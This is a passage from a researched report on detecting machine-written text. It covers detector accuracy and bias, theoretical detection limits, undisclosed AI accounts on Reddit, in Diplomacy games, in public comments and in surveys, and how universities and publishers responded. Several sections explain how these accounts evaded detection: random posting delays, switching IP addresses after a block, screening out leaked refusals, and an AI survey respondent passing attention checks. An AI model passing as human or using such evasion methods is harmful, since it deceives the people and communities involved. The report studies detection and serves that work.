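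Later tests showed that bias against non-native English writers depends on the detector. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website for English learners, and did equally well on versions with corrected grammar. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also concludes that carefully developed detectors needn't have this bias, though it finds none that does well on every kind of writing.

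In the largest test, *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts from an editing company's records. The manuscripts were by non-native speakers and were tested before and after a native speaker had edited them. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treated as free of AI text, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on how highly a model ranks each word. The 100% rate was probably due more to a badly chosen threshold than to how the writers wrote.

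Editing the manuscripts to sound more native raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker relative of DetectGPT, from 25% to 32%, but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. The author and content were the same in both versions, so the changes must have come from style. Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers and tested no commercial detectors, so they couldn't measure how unequally the detectors used in most schools treat native and non-native speakers.

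Autistic writers have also reported false accusations. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, it flagged 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the researchers inferred who was autistic only from where people posted.

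### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors: Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four models write a counterpart to each. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested newer versions of the same detectors in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

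Epoch AI also tested imitation. It showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by one of the authors and asked for a new piece in the same style. Each model then wrote on the same topic from a plain prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog.

| Detector | Human texts flagged, 2025 | Machine texts missed, 2025 | Human texts flagged, 2026 | Plain machine texts missed, 2026 | Imitations missed, 2026 |
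|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1 to 3% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0 to 3% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3 to 37% | 4% | 0% | 18% |

The ranges for 2025 cover the four models at a threshold of 0.5. Originality.ai's 37% is for Claude Opus 4, and much of it is due to the threshold. With a threshold chosen to suit each genre, Originality.ai missed no more than 5% of any model's texts in any genre. Jabarian and Imas chose those thresholds using the same texts, however, so this way of scoring is generous to the detector.

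Pangram and GPTZero detect plain machine text about as well as the five expert readers whom Russell and colleagues hired, and they can check far more of it. Text that imitates an author is harder to detect, mostly in scientific writing, where the detectors missed 24 to 29% of the imitations and Pangram missed almost half of Gemini's. Scientific prose is formal and follows conventions, so it may contain few personal habits for an imitation to get wrong.

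The zeros in the table don't rule out some false positives. Finding none in 1,992 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%, and finding none in 495 with a rate of up to about 0.7%. Jabarian and Imas also took their human passages from public collections, which a detector's developers could have used for training. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) points out that trained detectors can do well on familiar human text and badly on other kinds. Originality.ai flagged 10% of Epoch AI's fiction passages, although it had reliably recognised human texts in an Authors Guild test, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. Some other detectors in that test got every text wrong.

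Short texts caused more errors. On reviews of under 50 words, GPTZero flagged about 3% of the human ones and Pangram about 2%.

Text that a person wrote and a model polished is even harder to classify. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors on reviews of scientific papers, including some polished this way. Pangram classified 75% of the polished reviews as human, and GPTZero only 10.5%. Either label is defensible, because the ideas came from a person and some of the wording from a model. The open detectors generally did worse and couldn't reliably identify reviews written entirely by newer models.

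Jabarian and Imas included OpenAI's 2019 detector as a baseline. Its AUROC on the 2025 models ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the model and genre, and it flagged 95% of the human passages as AI. Park and colleagues got a similar 93%, but Chambers and Kelley found that it flagged under 2% of Reddit posts, and Chen and Kang found that it flagged 3% of human web articles. Genre is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The teams may have used different versions of the detector, or some may have mixed up its two output labels, but either way it was no longer of much use.

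### Judging chat transcripts

Chat messages are short and informal, and a persona prompt changes the style that a detector might look for. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party games. Each pair contained one conversation with a human witness and one with a machine, and the software had to pick the human.

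GPTZero was right 89% of the time when given only the witnesses' messages. The best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78% of the time, and GPT-5.5 was right 76% of the time. The interrogators in these conversations were right 55% of the time. DetectGPT was right only 46% of the time, but the researchers had paired it with a very small model to calculate its probabilities.

The persona prompts that had misled people also made the language models less accurate as detectors. Claude Opus 4.6 was 96% accurate against machines without a persona and 59% accurate against machines with one, while the interrogators' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, presumably because slang and lowercase typing leave many of the statistical patterns in a model's text in place. But GPTZero was only 59% accurate against ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 caught every time.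 ELIZA's canned replies are obviously mechanical to anyone following the conversation, but they don't resemble a language model's output.

The judges were newer than the models they were judging and may have been trained on text from those models. Detectors have the same advantage against models whose output their developers have had time to collect, but not against newly released ones.

### Is there a limit to detection?

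Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection must eventually fail. Their proof uses the total variation distance between human and machine text, D, which limits the gap between any detector's hit rate and its false positive rate. They showed that for every possible detector

AUROC ≤ ½ + D − D²/2

If D, the total variation distance between human and machine text, is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. A detector can catch 90% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones only if D is at least 0.89. The researchers expected better models to reduce D by imitating human text more closely. Their estimates of D did shrink as GPT-2 models got larger, though they admit that measuring it for real text is extremely difficult.

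Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the bound applies to a single sample, and that detection becomes possible again with more samples. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/D², so if a new model halves the distance D, a detector needs about four times as many samples to do as well as before. But a teacher with one essay can't get a hundred more. The simplest version of the proof also assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source, which isn't true if someone uses a model for every third post.

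Both results are correct and compatible. The disagreement is about how large D is, and the detectors give some evidence, because the gap between a detector's hit rate and its false positive rate can't exceed D. Pangram caught 90% of Epoch AI's imitations and flagged none of the human passages. Allowing for sampling error, D must have been near 0.9 or higher for those 500-word texts, even with 2026 models imitating a particular person's writing. Mitchell and colleagues had already suggested that D may not shrink steadily as models improve, since developers also train them for purposes other than matching human text.

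D could still be much smaller for other kinds of text. For example, a commercial detector missed almost all of the literary passages written by fine-tuned models, but a better detector might have found a difference between those passages and human writing.

### What a 1% false positive rate means

Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays, 500 of which are machine-written. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It will flag 450 machine-written essays and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so 17% of the 545 flagged essays will be by innocent students.

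The table shows the same calculation with OpenAI's figures for its 2023 classifier and with GPTZero's 2025 results for the model whose text it missed most often.

| Detector | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 130 | 855 | 87% |
| GPTZero in 2025 | 485 | 67 | 12% |

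The share of flagged essays that are false positives depends as much on how many students submit machine-written work as on the detector. If 1% of the essays were machine-written, the detector in the first row would flag 90 of them and 99 human-written ones, so more than half of the flagged essays would be false positives. If half the essays were machine-written, about 1% of those flagged would be false positives.

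An honest student who hands in 20 essays, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once if the detector's mistakes are independent. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because detectors respond to style and a student's style doesn't change much from one essay to the next. A 1% average could therefore mean that most students are never flagged, while a few who write plain, predictable English are flagged repeatedly.

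## AI accounts that went unnoticed in real online communities

Since 2019, researchers and others have put language models into real online communities without telling the people there. In most of the known cases, people found out only because the operator told them. People on a forum or in an online game seldom have a reason to run a detector, and unlike judges in a test, they don't know that some of what they see is artificial.

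### A thousand comments on Medicaid

US federal agencies must invite public comments on many of their decisions and consider the relevant ones. In October 2019, the agency that runs Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, was taking comments on Idaho's plan to add work requirements. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Max Weiss, who wrote the paper, submitted more than half of the comments.

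Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released first. He trained it further on almost 19,000 comments people had sent about similar plans in 17 other states, after replacing the names of states, cities and governors with Idaho's. The model wrote 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant.

Weiss's program submitted the comments at random intervals over four days. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments the agency received. After the first 897, the website stopped responding to the internet address they came from, but the program switched to 20 other addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and submitted the rest. Weiss reports no sign that anyone at the agency had questioned the comments themselves. He told the agency about them on the first working day after the consultation closed, and withdrew them.

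Weiss then tested whether people could have caught the comments by reading them. He had 108 Mechanical Turk workers judge 20 comments each, drawn from 50 of his machine-generated comments and 50 that other people had sent. All had first passed a test on six easy examples, which 90 other workers failed. They were right only 49.6% of the time. They called 69% of the machine's comments human and 67% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.06, where 0 means no ability to tell the two apart.

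Some of the human comments looked more mechanical than the model's. One began with "[Insert Comment Here]", presumably left over from a form letter, and only 29% of readers thought a person had sent it. Weiss had also improved the model's results by discarding half of the generated comments he read, but this took him little time. He estimated that the whole operation, excluding the reader test, cost under $100.

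### GPT-3 on a blog and on Reddit

In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, published GPT-3's writing on a blog. He gave the model a headline and an introduction, chose one of the versions it produced and barely edited it. One post went viral within hours, and the blog had more than 26,000 visitors. Porr said that only one person wrote to ask whether an AI was the author. A few commenters on a forum guessed that it was GPT-3, but other members downvoted their comments. Porr later revealed the experiment himself.

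That autumn someone connected GPT-3 to a Reddit account called thegentlemetre. The account posted about once a minute for more than a week on r/AskReddit, a forum with over 30 million users, according to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020). Some of its posts were about suicide. Some got hundreds of upvotes, according to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* (2020), so plenty of people read them, though nobody knows how many.

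The account was discovered after a Reddit user asked how anyone could write such long replies so fast, sometimes within a minute of the question, according to Gizmodo. The writer Philip Winston saw that post, read the account's replies and thought they resembled GPT-3's. Another user recognised them as the output of Philosopher AI, an app built on GPT-3. The posts stopped once the app's developer cut off the account's access.

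### CICERO in online Diplomacy

Meta built a program called CICERO to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and often break them. From August to October 2022, CICERO played 40 games on a public website against 82 people and sent them 5,277 messages. Its average score was more than double theirs.

No message during the games showed that a player thought they were playing with an AI. One player mentioned a suspicion in the chat after a game, but this didn't lead the others to identify CICERO.

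The website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but not that an AI was in their game. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) explains that Meta's researchers withheld this because they wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person and expected players to treat a known AI differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, several players had tried, often unsuccessfully, to identify the AI so that they could attack it. The researchers told all the participants about the AI after the experiments and asked willing participants for permission to publish their conversations.

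The players' silence is better evidence than silence on a forum would be, because anyone who spotted the AI could have used the knowledge to win. But the game also made it easier for CICERO to pass as human. Conversation in Diplomacy is mostly about the next few moves, and the players were short of time. They couldn't see each other's usernames during a game, so they couldn't connect an odd message with one from a previous game. CICERO sometimes contradicted its own plans, as people also do.

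### A social network with known bots

For *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) set up a private server on Mastodon, a social network that anyone can host, as a middle ground between a laboratory test and a real community. They told participants that some accounts were bots, but not how many. According to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, the experiment had three rounds of four days each, with bots running on GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2 in turn. The bots played ten characters who commented on world politics and linked the news to their own lives. After each round, participants guessed which accounts were bots and were right 42% of the time.

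This result isn't necessarily below chance, because the accounts may not have been half bots and half people. Suppose that 70 of 100 accounts were bots, and that participants couldn't tell the two apart and called 65% of each human. They would classify 44% of the accounts correctly.

The choice of character affected the results much more than the choice of model. Two of the least detected characters were women with political opinions, whom the researchers had described as organised and capable of strategic thinking. In a follow-up study, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), more than 1,000 people read discussion threads without joining in. These readers also scored about 42%, so the first group seems to have gained little advantage from talking to the bots for four days.

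### Four months on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich ran 34 accounts there that posted comments written by language models, without telling the forum's members, its moderators or Reddit.

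*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes how the accounts worked:

1. Software skipped any post that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models might not have had.
2. For some posts, a model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.
3. Language models drafted 16 replies, using those guesses where they had them.
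4. Another model compared the drafts in pairs until one was left, and a researcher checked that it wasn't harmful.
5. The account posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes and never less than ten.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. Many of the comments used invented personal backgrounds. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts posing as a male rape survivor, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released and found that 43% claimed a personal or professional identity.

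According to the team's summary, users "never raised concerns" that an AI might have written the comments. This is only limited evidence that nobody noticed, because the forum discourages members from saying they suspect AI. When the CMV Mod Team announced the experiment in the post *META* (2025), it had to explain that Rule 3 wouldn't stop members from discussing the fake accounts there. A member who became suspicious in January might have kept quiet or complained privately.

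The moderators learned of the experiment after it ended, when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025. They told the members on 26 April. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company hadn't known either, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Yet Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and Lee also said it had been able to detect many of them, as Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports. Lee's statements could both be true if Reddit removed the accounts one by one for breaking its terms of service, without realising that they belonged together or that language models wrote their comments.

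Jaidka and Ahmed compared the AI accounts' comments with arguments that people had written on the same forum. They found that the AI accounts were more adversarial, appealed to authority more often and relied more on outside sources than on experience. Plenty of people argue that way, so these differences could hardly have helped someone who read one comment and moved on, as people on a forum usually do. But the released comments average 46 per account, and even a weak cue becomes fairly reliable over that many.

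### AI respondents in online surveys

Often nobody reads the answers to an online survey as they come in. Researchers rely on attention checks to filter out careless people and simple bots, such as a question that tells the respondent to pick a particular answer. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of such checks in 6,000 trials. It answered as the same invented person throughout a survey, remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to that person's level of education.

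Westwood also tried questions designed to catch machines, including ones that a language model can answer but most people can't. The AI respondent evaded these too. Jones and Bergen had guarded against the same kind of test by telling GPT-4 in their persona prompts to be bad at maths.

This was a demonstration, so it shows that AI respondents could be in paid surveys but not how many are. It also affects research on detection, because many experiments recruited their judges online and used attention checks to decide whose answers to keep. An AI that passed those checks could be counted as a human judge. This couldn't have happened in the early experiments, because the models of 2019 to 2021 couldn't complete a survey unaided.

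### What exposed the accounts

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write their posts. Yang and Menczer found them by searching for phrases such as "as an AI language model", which ChatGPT used when it refused a request. The operator's software had posted the refusals along with everything else. Detectors that analysed only the text couldn't reliably distinguish the accounts' other posts from human ones.

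The table shows which clues turned up in each case from a real community.

| Case | Posting speed | Account or network records | Text | Did the operator reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid comments | Hidden by random intervals | Website blocked one address | No known suspicion | Yes |
| Porr's blog | No known clue | No known clue | A few readers guessed | Yes |
| r/AskReddit | First clue | App's developer cut off access | Resembled GPT-3 | No |
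| CICERO | No known clue | Usernames hidden | One player suspicious | Yes |
| r/changemyview | Hidden by random delays | Reddit removed 21 of 34 accounts | No known suspicion | Yes |
| Twitter botnet | No known clue | Accounts promoted each other | Posted refusals | No |

Speed exposed the AskReddit account, but it is the easiest clue to remove. Weiss and the Zurich team both added a random delay, whose only drawback is that each account posts less. Leaked refusals are almost as easy to fix, because a program can search for the same phrases before it posts.

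Account and network records are a more reliable way to detect AI accounts, because an operator who runs many accounts needs many addresses and sign-ups, however well the posts are written. These records were the only thing that worked against the Zurich accounts. But ordinary forum members can't see them, and Weiss got around a blocked address by using others.

Readers' suspicions alone seldom led to action. On Porr's blog and in CICERO's league, someone suspected an AI, but nobody acted on it. Several people stopped the AskReddit account by combining what they knew. One noticed how fast it posted, another recognised the model, a third knew the app, and the app's developer could cut off its access.

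### Estimating how many there are

Weiss's 55% is an unusually exact figure for the share of machine-written text in a public forum, and he could calculate it only because he kept a list. Outsiders have to infer the share from what they can see.

One way to detect fake comments is to look for repeated wording. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on net neutrality, and later analysis classified fewer than 4% of them as probably unique and authentic, as Weiss recounts. Many of the rest came from templates in which a program had swapped one phrase for another. A sentence with eight parts and three options for each has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions, but they all share a structure that software can find. GPT-2's comments didn't share a template, so this method would have counted them as authentic. It can also count real people as fake if they sign the same form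 letter.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a detector on about 2.4 million posts for *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share of posts it classified as AI-written rose from 1.8% to 37% on the blogging site Medium and from 2.1% to 39% on the question-and-answer site Quora, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. ChatGPT didn't exist at the start of that period, so most of the early flags were probably false positives. If the false positive rate stayed the same, the detector correctly flagged only about 1% of Reddit posts as AI-written at the end of the period.

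That figure leaves out posts the detector missed, and it counts posts, not accounts. The detector can't distinguish a person who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a post from a fully automated account. Estimates of "bot traffic" are even less relevant. Weiss cites an estimate that bots made up 38% of all internet traffic in 2018, but this includes programs that buy concert tickets or copy web pages and never talk to anyone.

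The known cases can't show how many AI accounts went unnoticed, because they include only accounts that someone found or confessed to running. Estimating the total requires dividing the number of exposed accounts by the share that get exposed, which the known cases don't show. A hundred exposed accounts would imply 200 in total if that share is 50%, but 10,000 if it is 1%.

The list is also unrepresentative in two opposite ways. Outsiders catch careless operators, like those who posted every minute or published ChatGPT's refusals, so the cases they find make AI accounts look clumsier than they are. The operators who confessed were mostly researchers, who kept their experiments small, stopped on schedule and had a reason to tell people afterwards. Someone running accounts for fraud or propaganda might be more careful than either group, or might run so many that the platform notices.

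When operators confess, they can reveal how many accounts they ran, which makes it possible to calculate the share that was removed. The Zurich team listed all 34 of its accounts, and Reddit had removed 62% of them. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 45 to 76%, but the true uncertainty is larger because accounts run by the same software probably get caught together. The rate also covers only one operator on one platform over one winter. A platform could measure its own rate by planting AI accounts and counting how many its staff and members report, but it would have to deceive its users to do it.

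## How schools, publishers and platforms responded

Schools, publishers and platforms can't rely on people to admit that they used a language model. Since 2023 they have tried five kinds of measure, only one of which depends on recognising AI text.

| What the measure relies on | Example | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The finished text | AI-text detectors | They miss some AI text and flag some honest writers |
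| Seeing the work done | Supervised and oral exams | They don't cover work done at home |
| The writer's word | Disclosure rules, bot labels | People can stay silent |
| Limits on volume | A daily cap on new books | Any text gets through below the cap |
| The writer's identity | Proof that a person holds the account | That person can paste in AI text |

### Machine-written exams at the University of Reading

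In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues tested whether markers at the University of Reading would notice exams written by GPT-4 (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). They created 33 fake student accounts and submitted 63 exams in five psychology modules. Real students submitted another 1,134. The exams were taken at home and required either short answers of up to 200 words or a 1,500-word essay. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a one-sentence prompt and submitted its answers almost unchanged, apart from removing reference lists and formatting the essays.

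The markers, who did not know about the experiment, flagged four of the 63 GPT-4 exams for possible misconduct, and only two of those flags mentioned AI. The other 94% passed as student work. GPT-4's marks averaged about five percentage points higher than the students', or half the width of a British degree class, and only 16% of students beat its median mark. It did worse than the students in the one final-year module, but only three of its exams were for that module.

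The markers' 94% miss rate isn't comparable with the near-chance accuracy of readers in experiments. Nobody had asked the markers to sort human exams from machine ones, and flagging an exam meant accusing a student of misconduct, which takes more than a hunch. The 6% is a hit rate, and calculating d′ would also require the share of human-written exams that markers flagged.

The markers had some reason to be alert, because ChatGPT was in the news every day and the school had told them to look for answers that seemed "too good to be true" or cited work that didn't support the claim. Some typed exam questions into ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious ones. But the exam system had no AI detector, so the result shows what markers missed, not that the answers contained no trace of GPT-4. The software for the essay exams checked for copied text, but this didn't help, and markers flagged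 none of the 17 machine-written essays.

### Universities adopt detectors, then drop them

By then many universities had a detector. Turnitin, a company whose software checks student work for copying, had added one in April 2023. The company first claimed that it caught 97% of ChatGPT's writing while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of human papers. It later conceded that results in real use differed from those in its own tests, as Scarfe and colleagues recount.

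Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022 and estimated that a 1% error rate would have mislabelled about 750 of them, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026).

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Vice provost Bill Davis gave three reasons in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (2026). The detector had checked 148,547 assignments in one term, so a 1% error rate would mean almost 1,500 false flags. A third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. Only instructors could see the results, so students couldn't raise a problem before an accusation.

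Both universities made their estimates by multiplying an assumed error rate by the number of papers, not by counting students who were wrongly accused. Washington State also assumed that every assignment was human-written. In the failed hearings, instructors had relied on a detector's result alone, which the university doesn't accept as sufficient evidence, so the outcomes don't establish that the students were innocent.

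The same memo argues that people can't replace the software because even expert readers wrongly flag 4% or more of human texts. That is true of some of the individual readers Russell and colleagues hired, but a majority vote of all five flagged none of the human articles. A university could use a similar panel for the few cases that reach a hearing, but it would be impractical for 150,000 assignments.

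Some of Washington State's teachers objected. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the faculty senate's forum, complains that the university removed the tool mid-semester without warning. It describes unauthorised AI use as a particular problem in online courses and writing-heavy programmes, where supervised exams are hardest to arrange.

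Other universities have also moved away from AI detectors. Indiana University's business school approves none and calls them "highly unreliable", according to Tom's Guide's *A major university just banned AI detectors*. *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) surveyed nine South African universities. Some had stopped using detectors, one had never used them, and many said a detector's result can't prove misconduct.

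It was reasonable to call most detectors "highly unreliable" in 2023, but the best commercial ones of 2025 and 2026 made very few mistakes on ordinary machine text, so several universities gave up on detection just as it was improving. However, neither of the two largest recent tests of commercial detectors included Turnitin's. Even a very accurate detector leads to some false accusations when it checks 150,000 assignments, and a student can do little to disprove one.

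Some British universities are leaving Turnitin altogether, for reasons only partly related to detection. Carrillo (2026), in *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash*, reports that 98% of UK universities use the company's software, though not necessarily its AI detector. Turnitin planned new terms that might have let it use students' work to develop AI tools, but after protests it postponed them until at least September 2027.

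Southampton and Newcastle cited those terms when they decided not to renew their contracts, according to *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026). Westminster instead said that the plagiarism checker was largely ineffective against AI-written work, because a model's essay isn't copied from anywhere, and that the AI detector risked false positives. University College London was reviewing its use of Turnitin in November, according to *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

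Many universities still rely on AI detectors. Louisiana State University had a university-wide Turnitin licence in January 2026 and admitted that the detector sometimes flags human writing and misses AI writing, according to WBRZ's *Navigating AI, students flagged for misconduct wait for hearing* (2026). One first-year student told the station that the detector had wrongly flagged her work and that her case was taking a long time to resolve.

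### Does the threat of a detector change what people write?

An AI-text detector that seldom caught anyone could still be useful if the threat of it discouraged cheating. Plagiarism software may have had this effect in one study of medical students, where plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% after their school introduced the software together with penalties. The result may not carry over to AI detectors, because students know they can avoid plagiarism by not copying, but don't know what makes a detector flag text as AI-written.

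In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, which also describes the plagiarism study, Tabach (2026) tested a warning about AI detection on 21 people. Each could use a chatbot to help write two short opinion pieces on remote work. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission, and the other nine didn't. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the one "written by a human". The judges didn't know that both writers had a chatbot.

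Judges picked the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time in 1,999 comparisons. The paper treats this as clearly better than chance (p = 0.0002), but that calculation assumes 1,999 independent results, and the judges were repeatedly reading the same 41 pieces. Judges called individual pieces human anywhere from about 30% to 76% of the time, so two small groups of writers could easily differ by a few points through luck. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and without that person the figure drops to about 52%.

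The warning didn't stop people from using AI. Warned writers spent about two minutes longer on each piece and sent the chatbot slightly more messages. In both groups, the typical submission was nearly identical to something the chatbot had written. Nobody faced a penalty, so a warning might have more effect in a real course. But if warnings work the way Tabach suggests, a school that announces a detector may get AI text that looks a little more human, along with some essays that students wrote themselves.

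### A false accusation in court

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024. His professor ran it through Turnitin, which gave it an AI score of 100%, and reported him for misconduct. Newby denied using AI to write the essay, though the professor said he had admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. The university upheld the accusation and sent him to a plagiarism workshop.

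Newby sued, and in January 2026 Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). She did not rule on who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin's detector is accurate. The professor had later emailed Newby, encouraging him to contest the finding, which the judge thought undermined the accusation. The university had also denied him an adviser and ignored his parents' results, and the official who decided the case had also handled the appeal.

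At least one of the three detectors was wrong about Newby's essay, and the scores alone can't show which. A university that opens a case because of a detector's result therefore needs other evidence to settle it, such as earlier drafts or a conversation about the essay. Adelphi's penalty was only a workshop, yet Newby needed 14 months and a lawsuit to get it removed.

### Supervised and oral exams

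Universities can avoid having to judge whether AI wrote a text by watching students produce it. Recent evidence for this approach comes from Roberto Serrano, who teaches mathematical economics at Brown University. He allowed take-home exams for the first time in spring 2026, after a shooting on campus. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to* (Svrluga, 2026) reports that the average midterm score was 96 out of 100, when it had usually been between the 60s and the 80s. ChatGPT solved one problem in an oddly roundabout way, and so did many of the students.

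Serrano held the final exam in person and told the class that the midterm would count only if the two sets of scores looked similar. Austin (2026) reports in *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final* that of the 86 students enrolled, 18 dropped the course, another nine missed the final, and the rest averaged 48.

Cheating can't explain all of that drop. The final was a different exam, and students had unlimited time for the midterm. The take-home format had probably also attracted weaker students, since the course normally had no more than 30 students. But 22 of the 27 students who left or stayed away had scored 100 on the midterm. If all 86 students took the midterm, that is 81% of those who avoided the final, compared with 31% of those who took the final. Students who had earned a perfect score honestly would have had the least reason to avoid a second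 exam.

The comparison covers one class with no control group, so it is much better evidence that students used AI on the take-home exam than that supervised exams measure learning well. Students can also cheat on supervised exams, for example with the hidden-camera calculators Svrluga mentions.

Supervised exams can disadvantage honest students too. Scarfe and colleagues note that take-home exams suit people with mental health conditions or caring responsibilities, and are cheaper to run. Returning to exam halls would also not protect coursework. When England's higher education regulator criticised some assessments as "not fit for purpose" in 2026, Kelly Coate, provost of a private university in London, replied that bringing back in-person exams would be the "worst thing" the sector could do. Coate considers them a poor test of students' skills, according to Times Higher Education's *Returning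 to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026).

Oral exams let a teacher ask follow-up questions about work a student did at home. Business schools have begun to bring them back, as Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reports. A student can still have an AI write the essay, but then has to understand it well enough to defend it. The drawback is time, since fifteen minutes for each of the 295 students in the largest of the Reading modules would add up to about 74 hours.

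Washington State now recommends an approach from the University of Sydney that divides assessments into those secured against AI and those that are not. This spares teachers from policing every assignment, because a few supervised ones can establish what a student can do.

### Limits and disclosure in publishing

Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine that accepts stories from anyone, closed to submissions in February 2023. It had received about 500 machine-written stories that month, many apparently from people hoping for quick money. Its editor, Neil Clarke, could usually recognise them because they were so bad, but someone still had to open and reject each one, and the number was growing fast. Honest writers couldn't submit either until the magazine reopened in March, several weeks later.

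In September 2023 Amazon set a permanent limit of three new books a day per author on its self-publishing service. That still allows more than 1,000 a year, so the cap can stop only the most extreme automated publishing. According to research summarised in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of new titles contained AI text by one estimate, which relied on an AI detector.

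Amazon also began to require authors to tell it about AI-generated content, but it doesn't check these disclosures or show them to buyers. A study of 14,419 self-published novels found books with a large amount of detected AI text selling well, and none of them disclosed it. A rule that nobody checks penalises the authors who obey it, since people who disclosed using AI were trusted less in 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants.

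Academic publishers also rely on disclosure. In January 2023 the journal Nature announced that a language model couldn't be an author and that researchers must say how they had used one. The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI conferences, let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it. In November 2025 Pangram, which makes one of the most accurate detectors, scanned the conference's roughly 76,000 public reviews and classified 21% as entirely AI-written.

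False positives can't explain such a high figure. If Pangram's error rate on these reviews was at most 0.2%, as its results on other human texts suggest, no more than about 120 of the 16,000 or so flagged reviews would be mistakes. Some flagged reviews may have been a person's opinions reworded by a model, and detectors can't reliably tell these from reviews that a model wrote from scratch. Still, the case shows that a detector can be useful for estimating how common AI text is in a large collection, where a few errors hardly matter, without accusing anybody in particular.

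### Readers who suspect a book

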